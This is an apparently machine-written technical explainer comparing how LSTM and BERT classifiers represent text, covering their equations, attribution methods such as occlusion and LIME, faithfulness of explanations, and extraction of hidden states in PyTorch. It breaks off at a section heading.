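# Explaining LSTM and BERT text classifiers: how their internal representations differ and how explanation methods read them

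## How an LSTM and a BERT classifier turn a text into a label

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of labels, for example "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In a neural classifier, a large network turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small final layer turns one of those vectors into a probability for each label. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) are two designs for the large network. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the best-known account of the LSTM in 1997, and Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins gave it its usual modern form in 1999. Devlin, Chang and colleagues described BERT in October 2018.

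An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward, while BERT processes all the words together and revises their vectors layer by layer. A method that explains a classifier by looking inside it therefore has different internal representations to work with in the two models. This section uses the sentence "The film was not good" as an example. Its label is "negative", but the word "good" alone suggests a positive label, so a classifier that gets it right for the right reason has to combine "good" with "not".

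BERT-type classifiers are still useful in production systems, even though large language models can label text on request. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three of them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English datasets. Their accuracy was competitive and often better, and their cost and latency were one to two orders of magnitude lower. Newer language models have since appeared, so the exact ratio is dated. The comparison included no recurrent classifiers, such as LSTMs. Outside text, LSTMs are used in energy forecasting and in modelling how rainfall becomes river flow.

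### The LSTM: one word at a time

The model first looks up a vector $x_t$ for each word, where $t$ is the time step, the word's position in the text. "The" is step 1 and "good" is step 5. At each step the LSTM computes two vectors from the current word and from what it computed a step earlier. The cell state $c_t$ is the internal memory. The hidden state $h_t$ is what the layer outputs at that word. In the form that Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give, with $h$ for the output, there are six equations:

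$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{(cell input)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{(cell state)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(output, the hidden state)}
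\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned in training and stay the same at every time step. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The three vectors that use $\sigma$ can therefore act as gates, because an entry near 0 blocks the number it multiplies and an entry near 1 lets it through. Both $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero.

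This example uses invented values for a single unit, one entry of these vectors, at the fourth word, "not". If the unit's memory after "was" is 0.5, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.8 and the cell input is −1, then the new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.35. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(−0.35), or about −0.17. When the model reads "good" at the next step, this hidden state enters all three gates and the cell input through the $U$ matrices. "Good" therefore produces different gate values after "not" than it would after "very", which is how the negation can affect the label.

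Some LSTMs add peephole connections, through which the cell state feeds the gates directly. Arras and colleagues leave these out because, in earlier work, they found them useful only for time series, not for language.

A plain LSTM has read nothing to the right of the current word. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second LSTM with its own weights that reads from "good" back to "The", and it joins the two hidden states at each word into one longer vector:

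$$h_t = [\overrightarrow{h}_t \,;\, \overleftarrow{h}_t].$$

Designers can also stack LSTMs. The second layer takes the first layer's $h_t$ as input in place of the word vector $x_t$ and applies the same six equations with its own weights. Each layer therefore has its own hidden state and cell state at every time step.

The classifier at the end needs one vector $s$ of fixed length, however long the text. The simplest choice is the final hidden state, $s = h_5$ for the example. In a bidirectional model this means the forward state at "good" joined to the backward state at "The", since each direction finishes at the opposite end. The alternative is pooling, which combines the hidden states of all the words. Mean pooling averages them, max pooling keeps the largest value of each unit across the words, and attention pooling takes an average with learned weights. The choice matters for explanation.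 With the final state, "film" can reach the label only through the steps that follow it, while with mean pooling its own hidden state also contributes a fifth of $s$ directly. The last layer then computes

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_s s + b_s),$$

where softmax exponentiates each label's score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label over many labelled examples.

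In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained such models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled with five grades of sentiment. The bidirectional LSTM reached 52.6% accuracy on sentences, the one-directional LSTM 50.1%, and an older recurrent network without gates 45.3%.

### BERT: all the tokens at once

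BERT is a stack of Transformer encoder layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a model designed for translation that uses no recurrence. BERT-base, the version most explanation studies would call standard, has 12 layers, 768-entry vectors and about 110 million parameters.

BERT splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words stay whole, but a rare word is split into several pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where "##" shows that the piece continues a word. Explanation methods for BERT therefore score pieces first, and anyone who wants word scores has to decide how to combine them. The five words of the example are common enough to stay whole. BERT adds a [CLS] token at the start and a separator token at the end, so the input has seven tokens.

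Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the word piece, its position in the sequence, and its segment. The segment vector distinguishes the first text from the second in tasks that compare two texts. In the example, every token belongs to the first. The attention computation described next does not otherwise account for word order, so without position vectors BERT would give the [CLS] token the same result for the example and for any shuffling of its words. BERT's input is limited to 512 tokens because Devlin and colleagues trained it on sequences no longer than that.

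Stack the seven vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. A layer's first block is attention, in which every token receives a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens, itself included. One attention head computes

$$Q = XW^Q,\quad K = XW^K,\quad V = XW^V,\qquad A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{head} = AV.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are called queries, keys and values. The dot product of the query of "good" with the key of "not" is the pair's raw score. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the entry $A_{ij}$ is token $j$'s share of the average that token $i$ receives. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query, is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products of vectors with many entries grow so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight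 on one token and passes back almost no gradient.

Each layer of BERT-base has 12 heads, each with its own matrices and working in 64 dimensions. The layer joins the 12 outputs into a vector of 768 entries and multiplies it by one more matrix. For the example sentence, every head produces a 7 × 7 table of attention weights, so the model's 12 layers produce 144 tables with 7,056 weights in total.

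The layer's second block is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The network expands each token's vector from 768 entries to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and reduces the result back to 768 entries.

Around each block the model has a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output, and then layer normalisation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, defined the operation as follows for a vector $a$ with $H$ entries:

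$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i,\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(a_i-\mu)^2},\qquad \operatorname{LN}(a) = \frac{g}{\sigma}\odot(a-\mu) + b.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation (the gates above use the same letter for a function), and the learned vectors $g$ and $b$ set a new scale and shift. In BERT, $a$ is the vector of a single token and $H$ is 768. A whole layer then turns $X$ into $X'$ in two steps:

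$$Y = \operatorname{LN}\big(X + \operatorname{MultiHead}(X)\big),\qquad X' = \operatorname{LN}\big(Y + \operatorname{FFN}(Y)\big).$$

The normalisation comes after the addition, so it rescales both the copied input and the block's new contribution. This happens twice in each layer, or 24 times between the first layer's input and the last layer's output, and every path from a word's starting vector to the label passes through it.

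After layer 12, the classifier uses only the vector $C$ at the [CLS] token, although the other six tokens have influenced $C$ through attention. The label probabilities are $\operatorname{softmax}(CW^\top)$, where $W$ has one row of 768 weights per label. For two labels, $W$ adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million or so.

Those existing weights come from pre-training on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues hid or altered 15% of the tokens and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict from $C$ whether the second of two passages followed the first. They then fine-tuned the model by training all its weights on labelled examples of the actual task, with three passes over the data for their sentence tasks. They note that $C$ is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. An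 explanation based on the [CLS] vector of a model that has only been pre-trained therefore uses a vector that nobody has trained to summarise sentiment.

On SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford sentiment data, BERT-base scored 93.5%, against 90.4% for a bidirectional LSTM with attention on top of ELMo, an earlier system of pre-trained LSTMs. Two-way reading alone does not explain the gap. When Devlin and colleagues pre-trained the same Transformer to read only from left to right and dropped the passage task, its SST-2 score on development data fell only from 92.7% to 92.1%, while its score on recognising paraphrases fell from 86.7% to 77.5%. For short sentiment texts, reading direction seems to affect accuracy less than it affects which words each internal vector can carry information about.

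The two models also differ in how many steps information from a word takes to reach the classifier. In a one-directional LSTM that classifies from its final state, information from "The" goes through four more updates, or 499 if the text has 500 words. In BERT, information from any token can reach [CLS] in a single layer, though eleven more layers then mix the result.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

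Most explanations of text classifiers are attributions, which score each input word by how much it contributed to the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes an attribution as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one real number per token. The attribution for the example is five numbers, which a program typically displays as coloured highlights.

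Such a display can be good in two separate ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. Highlights on "not" and "good" would be highly plausible. They would be unfaithful, however, if the classifier had predicted "negative" because "was" happened to be more frequent in the negative reviews of its training data. A faithful explanation would then highlight "was", which people would find implausible.

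*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of such a silly explanation. It examined a classifier (neither an LSTM nor BERT) that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who judged explanations by how sensible they look would have rejected this one and missed that the classifier was useless outside its dataset.

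Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users do better work without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its decisions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem, since an explanation can persuade people whether or not it is faithful.

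The remaining evidence is indirect. The most common tests change the input. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the tester removes the highlighted words, and sufficiency measures whether those words alone preserve the prediction. Sun points out that these changes can produce texts unlike any in the training data, and describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, because explanations lose information when they simplify. They call for reporting how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or region of inputs. That seems the right standard for comparing LSTMs with BERT, since a method may work well on only one of them.

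### Explaining from the outside: occlusion and LIME

Some attribution methods need only the ability to submit texts and read off probabilities. Occlusion is the simplest. It removes one word at a time and records the change:

$$a_j = p_k(x) - p_k(x \text{ without word } j),$$

where $k$ is the label that the model predicted for the full text. *AISA* (2026), on a safety assistant for highway construction, applies exactly this formula to written narratives. A large positive score means that the word supported the prediction, a negative score that it pushed the other way, and a score near zero that the prediction did not depend on it. The example sentence takes six runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one for each missing word.

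Li and colleagues used a variant on their three recurrent models, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word is erased. This suits analysing errors better than explaining predictions, because the model may not have chosen the correct label. Erasing "greatest" gave an average score of 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in the one-directional LSTM and 0.7 in the network without gates. They suggest that gates help a model focus on sentiment words. However, their formula divides by the model's original loss, so a more confident model gets a higher score for the same absolute change, which may account for part of the difference. The negative scores are perhaps more useful, because they identify words whose erasure moves the model towards the correct label. For example, "flat, but with a revelatory performance" is labelled negative, and erasing "revelatory"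 moved the bidirectional model towards that label.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many random subsets of words and fits a simple model to the results. It proceeds as follows:

1. Represent the text by a list $x'$ of ones, one for each distinct word.
2. Draw random variants $z'$ in which some of the ones become zeros, delete the corresponding words, and run the classifier on each shortened text $z$ to get $f(z)$.
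3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance such as cosine distance and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets.
4. Choose at most $K$ words, and find the word weights $w$ that minimise $\sum \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$.

The weights $w$ are the attribution. A small calculation shows how far the two methods can differ on one and the same classifier. Let the probabilities be these (the numbers are invented), and let only "not" and "good" vary:

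| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.90 |
| The film was good | 0.10 |
| The film was not | 0.60 |
| The film was | 0.50 |

Occlusion gives "not" a score of 0.80 and "good" a score of 0.30. These add up to 1.10, but removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.40, because each word's effect depends on whether the other is present. A linear fit with a constant term gives "not" 0.45 and "good" −0.05 when all four texts have equal weight. The scores become 0.57 and 0.07 when the full sentence has weight 1, each text missing one word has weight 0.5, and the text missing both has weight 0.25. Whether "good" counts for or against "negative" therefore depends on the method and, within LIME, on the width $\sigma$.

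Each of these answers is calculated correctly, but a sum of separate word scores cannot express "not good". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. They propose measuring how well the fit matches the classifier and showing users the result. They also describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in the fitting.

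When words are deleted, the remaining text may no longer make sense to the model, as *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) observes. For example, "The film was not" is hardly a sentence. Deletion also affects the two architectures differently. Without "not", an LSTM runs one time step fewer. In BERT, "good" moves up one place and receives a different position vector, so the score for "not" includes the effect of that shift. Replacing "not" with BERT's mask token keeps the positions intact, but that token never occurs in fine-tuning.

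Despite these faults, occlusion and LIME work the same way on both models, and anyone can run them on a classifier that is available only as a service. They cannot show where in the computation "not" and "good" were combined. A method that shows this needs access to the model's internals: hidden states, gate values, attention weights, or the gradients that measure how the output responds to small changes in them. Li and colleagues applied erasure to internal states by setting single hidden units to zero in feed-forward networks that tagged words. Doing the same in an LSTM would require choosing a layer and a time step, and a change to the cell state at "film" would carry over to every later word. In BERT, it would require choosing a layer and a token, and a change to the vector of "film" can reach all seven tokens in the next layer.

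## What a layer is in each model, and what each hidden vector can contain

Each hidden vector in an LSTM or BERT belongs to one position in the text and one layer. The two models compute these vectors in different orders. The order determines which words can influence a vector and whether that vector can influence the label.

### Position and depth

In a stacked LSTM, the hidden state at layer $n$ and time step $t$ has two inputs, the state one layer down at the same word and the state one word earlier in the same layer. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the rule as

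$$h_t^{(n)} = \mathcal{H}\big(W^{(n)} h_t^{(n-1)} + U^{(n)} h_{t-1}^{(n)} + b^{(n)}\big),\qquad h_t^{(0)} = x_t,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ stands for the LSTM's gate and memory equations. They describe recurrent networks as "inherently deep in time", since each hidden state is a function of all the earlier ones, and they asked whether stacking layers adds anything to that. In their speech recognition experiments it did. Going from one layer to five cut the error rate on speech sounds from 23.9% to 18.4%. Width was a poor substitute: a single layer of 622 units had an error rate of 23.0%, while three layers of 250 units, with about the same number of weights, had 18.6%. They ran each network only once, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be noise.

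In BERT, the vector at layer $l$ and position $i$ depends on the vectors at all positions one layer down:

$$x_i^{(l)} = F^{(l)}\big(x_i^{(l-1)};\; x_1^{(l-1)},\dots,x_n^{(l-1)}\big).$$

The right-hand side contains no vector from layer $l$ itself, so a computer can calculate all seven of the layer's vectors for the example sentence at once. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for dropping recurrence. The number of successive operations is proportional to the length of the text in a recurrent layer and constant in an attention layer. A two-layer bidirectional LSTM takes ten successive steps on "The film was not good" and would take 1,000 on a text of 500 words. The two directions of a layer can run at the same time, so each layer takes one step per word, but the second layer can't start until both directions of the first have finished. BERT-base goes through its 12 layers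 whatever the length of the text.

In both models, each layer has its own weights and uses them at every position. An LSTM layer applies its function five times in a row, feeding each result into the next step, while a BERT layer applies its function to all seven positions simultaneously. By the end of an LSTM's first layer, information from "The" may already have gone through five updates, so a finding about "early layers" in BERT has no obvious counterpart in an LSTM.

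### How many numbers the example produces

Take a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with 256 units per direction. At every word, in each layer and each direction, it computes six vectors: the cell input, the three gates, the cell state and the hidden state. For five words that makes

$$5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 6 \times 256 = 30{,}720$$

numbers, of which a sixth (5,120) are hidden states. BERT-base has 13 levels of hidden vectors, namely the starting vectors, usually numbered layer 0, and the outputs of the 12 layers. With seven tokens this gives $13 \times 7 \times 768 = 69{,}888$ hidden values, and the 144 attention maps of 7 × 7 come on top.

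The two totals are not directly comparable because the LSTM's includes internal quantities such as gates, while BERT's leaves out the queries, keys and values and the 3,072 intermediate entries of each feed-forward network. Including those would add 451,584 numbers to BERT's total. An explanation method always uses only some of a model's internal quantities, and someone has to justify which ones.

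The LSTM's total and the number of BERT's hidden values both grow in proportion to the length of the text. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the length, because each attention map has a value for every ordered pair of tokens (*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, 2019). The pairs are ordered because the share of "not" in the average for "good" is a separate value from the share of "good" in the average for "not". At its limit of 512 tokens, BERT has about 5.1 million hidden values and 37.7 million attention weights.

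### Which words a vector can depend on

The equations settle which words can affect a vector, before any experiment. For the vectors at "not":

| Vector at "not" | Input that can affect it |
|---|---|
| LSTM, layer 1, forward | The, film, was, not |
| LSTM, layer 1, backward | not, good |
| LSTM, layer 2, either direction | all five words |
| BERT, layer 0 | "not" and its position |
| BERT, layers 1 to 12 | all seven tokens |

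In the first bidirectional layer, the joined vector at "not" covers the whole sentence, but no single unit in it depends on words from both sides of "not". Units in the second layer can depend on both sides, because both of its directions receive the first layer's joined vectors as input. For example, the second layer's forward state at "The", its first step, can depend on "good".

This matters for any method that compares successive states. In a one-directional LSTM, the change from the state at "was" to the state at "not" shows the effect of reading "not" after "The film was". In the second layer of a bidirectional LSTM, the same change may be due partly to "good", which comes later in the text.

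The starting vector of the [CLS] token in BERT is the same for every text, so it contains no information about any particular text. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) show this in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, using a synthetic sentiment task in which changing a single word flips the label. A linear classifier on the [CLS] vector at layer 0 of a pre-trained Transformer was right 50% of the time, which is chance for two labels. It reached high accuracy on the [CLS] vectors of later layers.

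The table gives upper limits on what each hidden vector can contain. In the LSTM, a forget gate near zero can remove information about "The film" from every later state. A BERT vector can in principle depend on a distant token but in practice change very little when that token changes.

### The bottleneck in an LSTM

Suppose a one-directional LSTM with a single layer of 256 units has just processed "The film was not". Later steps can use only the information about these words that is in $h_4$ and $c_4$. Together, these vectors contain 512 numbers, and the state would be the same size after 400 words. If another opening produced the same 512 numbers, the model would process every continuation identically, and a classifier that uses the final state would give the same probabilities.

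*Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports that several kinds of recurrent network could remember nearly as many random inputs as they had hidden units, and concludes that remembering inputs over time is apparently not a practical bottleneck. This seems plausible for sentiment, because labeling a review requires much less information than reproducing it.

The model may not learn to carry the relevant words forward. Arras and colleagues stress that the cell state is a running sum. A memory cell with no input gate and a forget gate at 1 adds up its inputs, so the first word can count for as much as the last. But a forget gate even slightly below 1 makes a large difference over many words. If we follow only the direct path through the cell state, a forget gate of 0.99 preserves about 37% of an entry after 100 words, and one of 0.9 preserves about 0.003%.

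Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, found the problem in trained text classifiers. They used single-layer bidirectional LSTMs with 256 units on texts of more than 100 words. At test time they padded film reviews with random Wikipedia sentences, which should not change the sentiment. When the classifier used only the end states, padding on both sides, which leaves the review in the middle, hurt performance more than padding on one side. Early in training, the gradients at the middle hidden states of such a model had shrunk to around $10^{-6}$, so the middle words had almost no influence on what it was learning.

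Max pooling and attention pooling made the model much more robust to the padding. Mean pooling did not, although it also gives every hidden state a direct path to the classifier. Such a path evidently does not guarantee that the model uses the word at that position. Maini and colleagues suspect that weighting every state equally dilutes the important ones.

In BERT, information can bypass any single position. Each layer passes one vector per token to the next, 5,376 numbers in total for the example and more for longer texts. If an experimenter overwrites the vector at "was" with zeros after layer 5, information from "The" can still reach "good" or [CLS] directly in layer 6. In the one-directional LSTM, overwriting both $h_3$ and $c_3$ would remove "The film was" from every later step. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes this difference in terms of the path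 length between two tokens, which grows with the text in a recurrent network trained by ordinary backpropagation and stays constant in a Transformer.

BERT also has a bottleneck, but it comes at the end, where a standard classifier uses a single vector of 768 numbers.

### Final-layer word vectors that cannot affect the label

A standard BERT classifier computes the label probabilities $p$ from the final [CLS] vector $C$ alone, so for the final vector of every other token $j$

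$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x^{(12)}_j} = 0.$$

The zero is exact, so replacing the final vectors at "not" and "good" with random numbers would not change the probabilities at all. Many implementations put an additional layer between $C$ and the labels, as in the formula in *DecompX* (2023), but that layer also takes only the [CLS] vector as input.

One layer down, the situation is different. To compute $C$, each attention head of layer 12 forms the sum

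$$\sum_j A_{\text{CLS},j}\; x^{(11)}_j W^V,$$

which includes the layer-11 vector of every token. The vector at "good" can therefore affect the label at layers 0 to 11 and cannot affect it at layer 12. The same reasoning applies to the attention maps of the last layer, where only the [CLS] row counts. In the example that is 84 of 588 weights. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, follow this logic when they combine scores across layers: from the combined matrix for the last layer they keep only the [CLS] row. Marion and colleagues point out that considering [CLS] alone is mathematically valid for a single attention layer and fails for a stack, since every position then contributes to the layers above.

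In an LSTM that classifies from its final state, every hidden vector can affect the label. For example, the LSTM uses its top-layer hidden state at "film" to compute the one at "was", so the state at "film" can still affect the label.

BERT's final word vectors can still contain information about the label. In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) took the prediction from other positions instead of [CLS], and accuracy on SST-2 fell by only 1.2% on average, from a baseline of 92.43%. They attribute this to "diffusion of information", in which the vectors at different positions become more similar from layer to layer. The final vector at "film" may therefore contain nearly everything needed to predict "negative" and still have played no part in the model's prediction. If an explanation method finds sentiment in that vector, the information is really there, but it did not cause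 the label.

Goyal and colleagues used the redundancy to speed up BERT. Their version discards more word vectors at each layer (in their illustration, 80 of 128 remain after the first layer and 3 after the last) and runs up to 4.5 times faster with less than 1% loss of accuracy. *Length-Adaptive Transformer* (2020) notes that this works only when the task is to label a whole sequence. A model that labels each word needs the discarded vectors.

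All of this depends on how the classifier is attached. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) describes variants that also use other tokens and earlier layers, and in a model that pools over tokens, the final word vectors do affect the prediction. Accuracy is of little use for telling which design a model has, because Maini and colleagues found that, with pre-trained Transformers, other ways of pooling changed the result on film reviews by only about 0.2%. Explaining a BERT classifier therefore requires checking what its last step takes as input.

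### Does the vector at "good" still represent "good"?

Visualisations usually label each of BERT's vectors, at every layer, with the word at its position. This assumes that the vector still represents that word, even though it can depend on the whole text from layer 1. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, using BERT-base before any fine-tuning. They ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through the model and trained a separate map for each layer from a hidden vector back to the starting vector at the same position. A token counted as identified if the map's output was closer to the token's own starting vector than to any other in the same input.

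Without a map, hidden vectors stayed close to their own starting vectors up to about layer 4, and the identification rate then declined steadily. With a trained linear map and cosine distance, 93% of tokens were still identifiable at layer 12. But a map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, so the form of the information changes across layers.

The task behind the 93% figure was somewhat easier than it sounds, because the inputs averaged 58 tokens and there were only about that many candidates to choose from. The starting vectors also contain each token's position, which could help. Brunner and colleagues respond to the concern about position by citing evidence that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3.

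They then asked how much of a hidden vector is due to its own word. They measured how strongly the vector at position $j$ responds to a small change in each starting vector $i$, and expressed this as a share:

$$c^{(l)}_{i,j} = \frac{\big\lVert \partial x^{(l)}_j / \partial x^{(0)}_i \big\rVert_2}{\sum_k \big\lVert \partial x^{(l)}_j / \partial x^{(0)}_k \big\rVert_2}.$$

The median share of a token's own starting vector in its hidden vector was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share in 30% of cases. Even so, 10.7% is about six times what an equal split among 58 tokens would give. A word can still be recoverable from a vector that comes mostly from other tokens, because a linear map can pick out the directions that encode the word and disregard the rest.

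Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, reached a very different estimate of how much each layer mixes. They split the output of an attention block into a part from the token itself and a part from the other tokens, and compared the lengths of the two parts. Going by attention weights alone, 97.1% of the result comes from other tokens. Including the residual connection and layer normalisation lowered the figure to 18.8% on average, with a range of 1.3% to 61.3%. They consider this consistent with the high identifiability, since BERT would be mixing in context gradually.

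A token's own share is about 81% in a typical block by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, but 31% after the first layer by Brunner and colleagues' measure. Part of the gap probably comes from how they add up contributions. Brunner and colleagues add the lengths of the separate contributions, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the contributions as vectors and then take the length of the sum. Suppose that a token's own contribution has length 1 and that 57 others have length 0.04 each, all at right angles to one another. The lengths of the other contributions add up to 2.28, which makes the token's own share 30%. The length of their vector sum is only $0.04\sqrt{57} \approx 0.30$, which makes the token's own share 77%. The measures also differ because Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the feed-forward network, and because Brunner and colleagues use a gradient, which reflects changes in the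 attention weights. A percentage of context in a BERT vector is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it. Later work has proposed further measures, including those in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023).

A trained map might also create some of the identifiability it is used to measure. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* by training no map. They fed each layer's hidden vectors into BERT's pre-trained output layer, which picks a word piece from the entire vocabulary. On SST-2, the output layer reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers of most models they tried, but it did worse for BERT-large. In one example, it returned "sad" at layer 12 where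 the input had "bitter", a different word that suits the context. Fine-tuning on SST-2 affected only the last few layers.

Those layers matter most here because a deployed classifier is a fine-tuned model. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) took a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews and listed the vocabulary entries closest to each hidden vector. In the review they print, the vector at "ashamed" was closest to "ashamed" up to layer 9, but at layer 10 it was closer to the separator token. At layer 12 its nearest entries included "2005", "courses" and "productive", and the vectors at many other positions in the review were closest to "scenery". This is a single review, and a trained map might still have recovered the words, but the example shows that we can't assume a final-layer vector labelled "ashamed" represents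 that word.

The likely explanation is how the classifier is attached. The final word vectors cannot affect the label, and therefore cannot affect the training loss, so fine-tuning does not directly train them to keep representing their words. They still change, because layer 12 applies the same weights at every position and training adjusts those weights to suit [CLS]. Conti and colleagues take their results as support for using the first layers as a proxy in explanations. Early vectors are easier to match to words, but an early vector at "good" may not yet reflect "not", and a faithful explanation of the example has to account for how the two words combine.

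An LSTM's hidden state at each word reflects the words read so far, so it is safer to treat it as the state after reading that word than as a representation of the word alone. In the first section's worked example, the memory at "not" combined 0.45 carried over from "The film was" with −0.80 added at "not". If the input gate had been near zero, the state at "not" would have contained almost nothing about that word.

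The same caution applies to attention in BERT. A high attention weight from "good" to "not" in layer 10 is a weight on the vector at the position of "not", which by then can contain information from other words. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) found that attention weights agree closely with gradient-based scores for a head's immediate inputs, with a mean correlation above 0.7 in all but two of the 144 heads. Attention weights differed considerably from gradient-based scores for the original words.

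## Getting the intermediate states out of a running model

Standard software returns only some of the vectors an explanation method may need. PyTorch is a library for building neural networks, Hugging Face's Transformers supplies BERT as a PyTorch model, and Captum provides explanation methods for PyTorch models. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.14 in September. The current stable releases of Transformers and Captum are 5.14.0 and 0.9.0, and Captum 0.9.0 needs PyTorch 2.3 or later according to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. Versions matter because Captum's BERT tutorials date from Transformers 4.3, and Transformers has since changed how it collects hidden states.

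### What PyTorch's LSTM module returns

PyTorch's standard LSTM module, `nn.LSTM`, processes a whole text in one call and returns three tensors (arrays of numbers). According to PyTorch's *LSTM* documentation, `output` contains the top layer's hidden state at every word, `h_n` contains the final hidden state of each layer and direction, and `c_n` contains the corresponding cell states.

The two-layer bidirectional LSTM with 256 units per direction computes 30,720 numbers for "The film was not good". Its `output` has five rows of 512 entries, and `h_n` and `c_n` have four rows of 256 each. The top layer's final hidden states appear in both `output` and `h_n`, so the call returns only 4,096 of those numbers, about 13%. It leaves out all the gates and cell inputs, and all the cell states and first-layer hidden states except the final ones.

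In a bidirectional model, the last row of `output` joins the forward direction's final state to the backward direction's first state. With a single layer, the backward half of that row is computed from "good" alone. The backward direction's final state is in the second half of the first row, at "The". In *BiLSTM*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user compared the last row with `h_n` and found that only the first half matched. The last two rows of `h_n` contain the final states of both directions. A classifier trained on the last row of `output` might still be fairly accurate, since the forward half is computed from the whole text. An explanation of that classifier has to use the same row, because the label depends on it.

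### Recovering the gates and the earlier cell states

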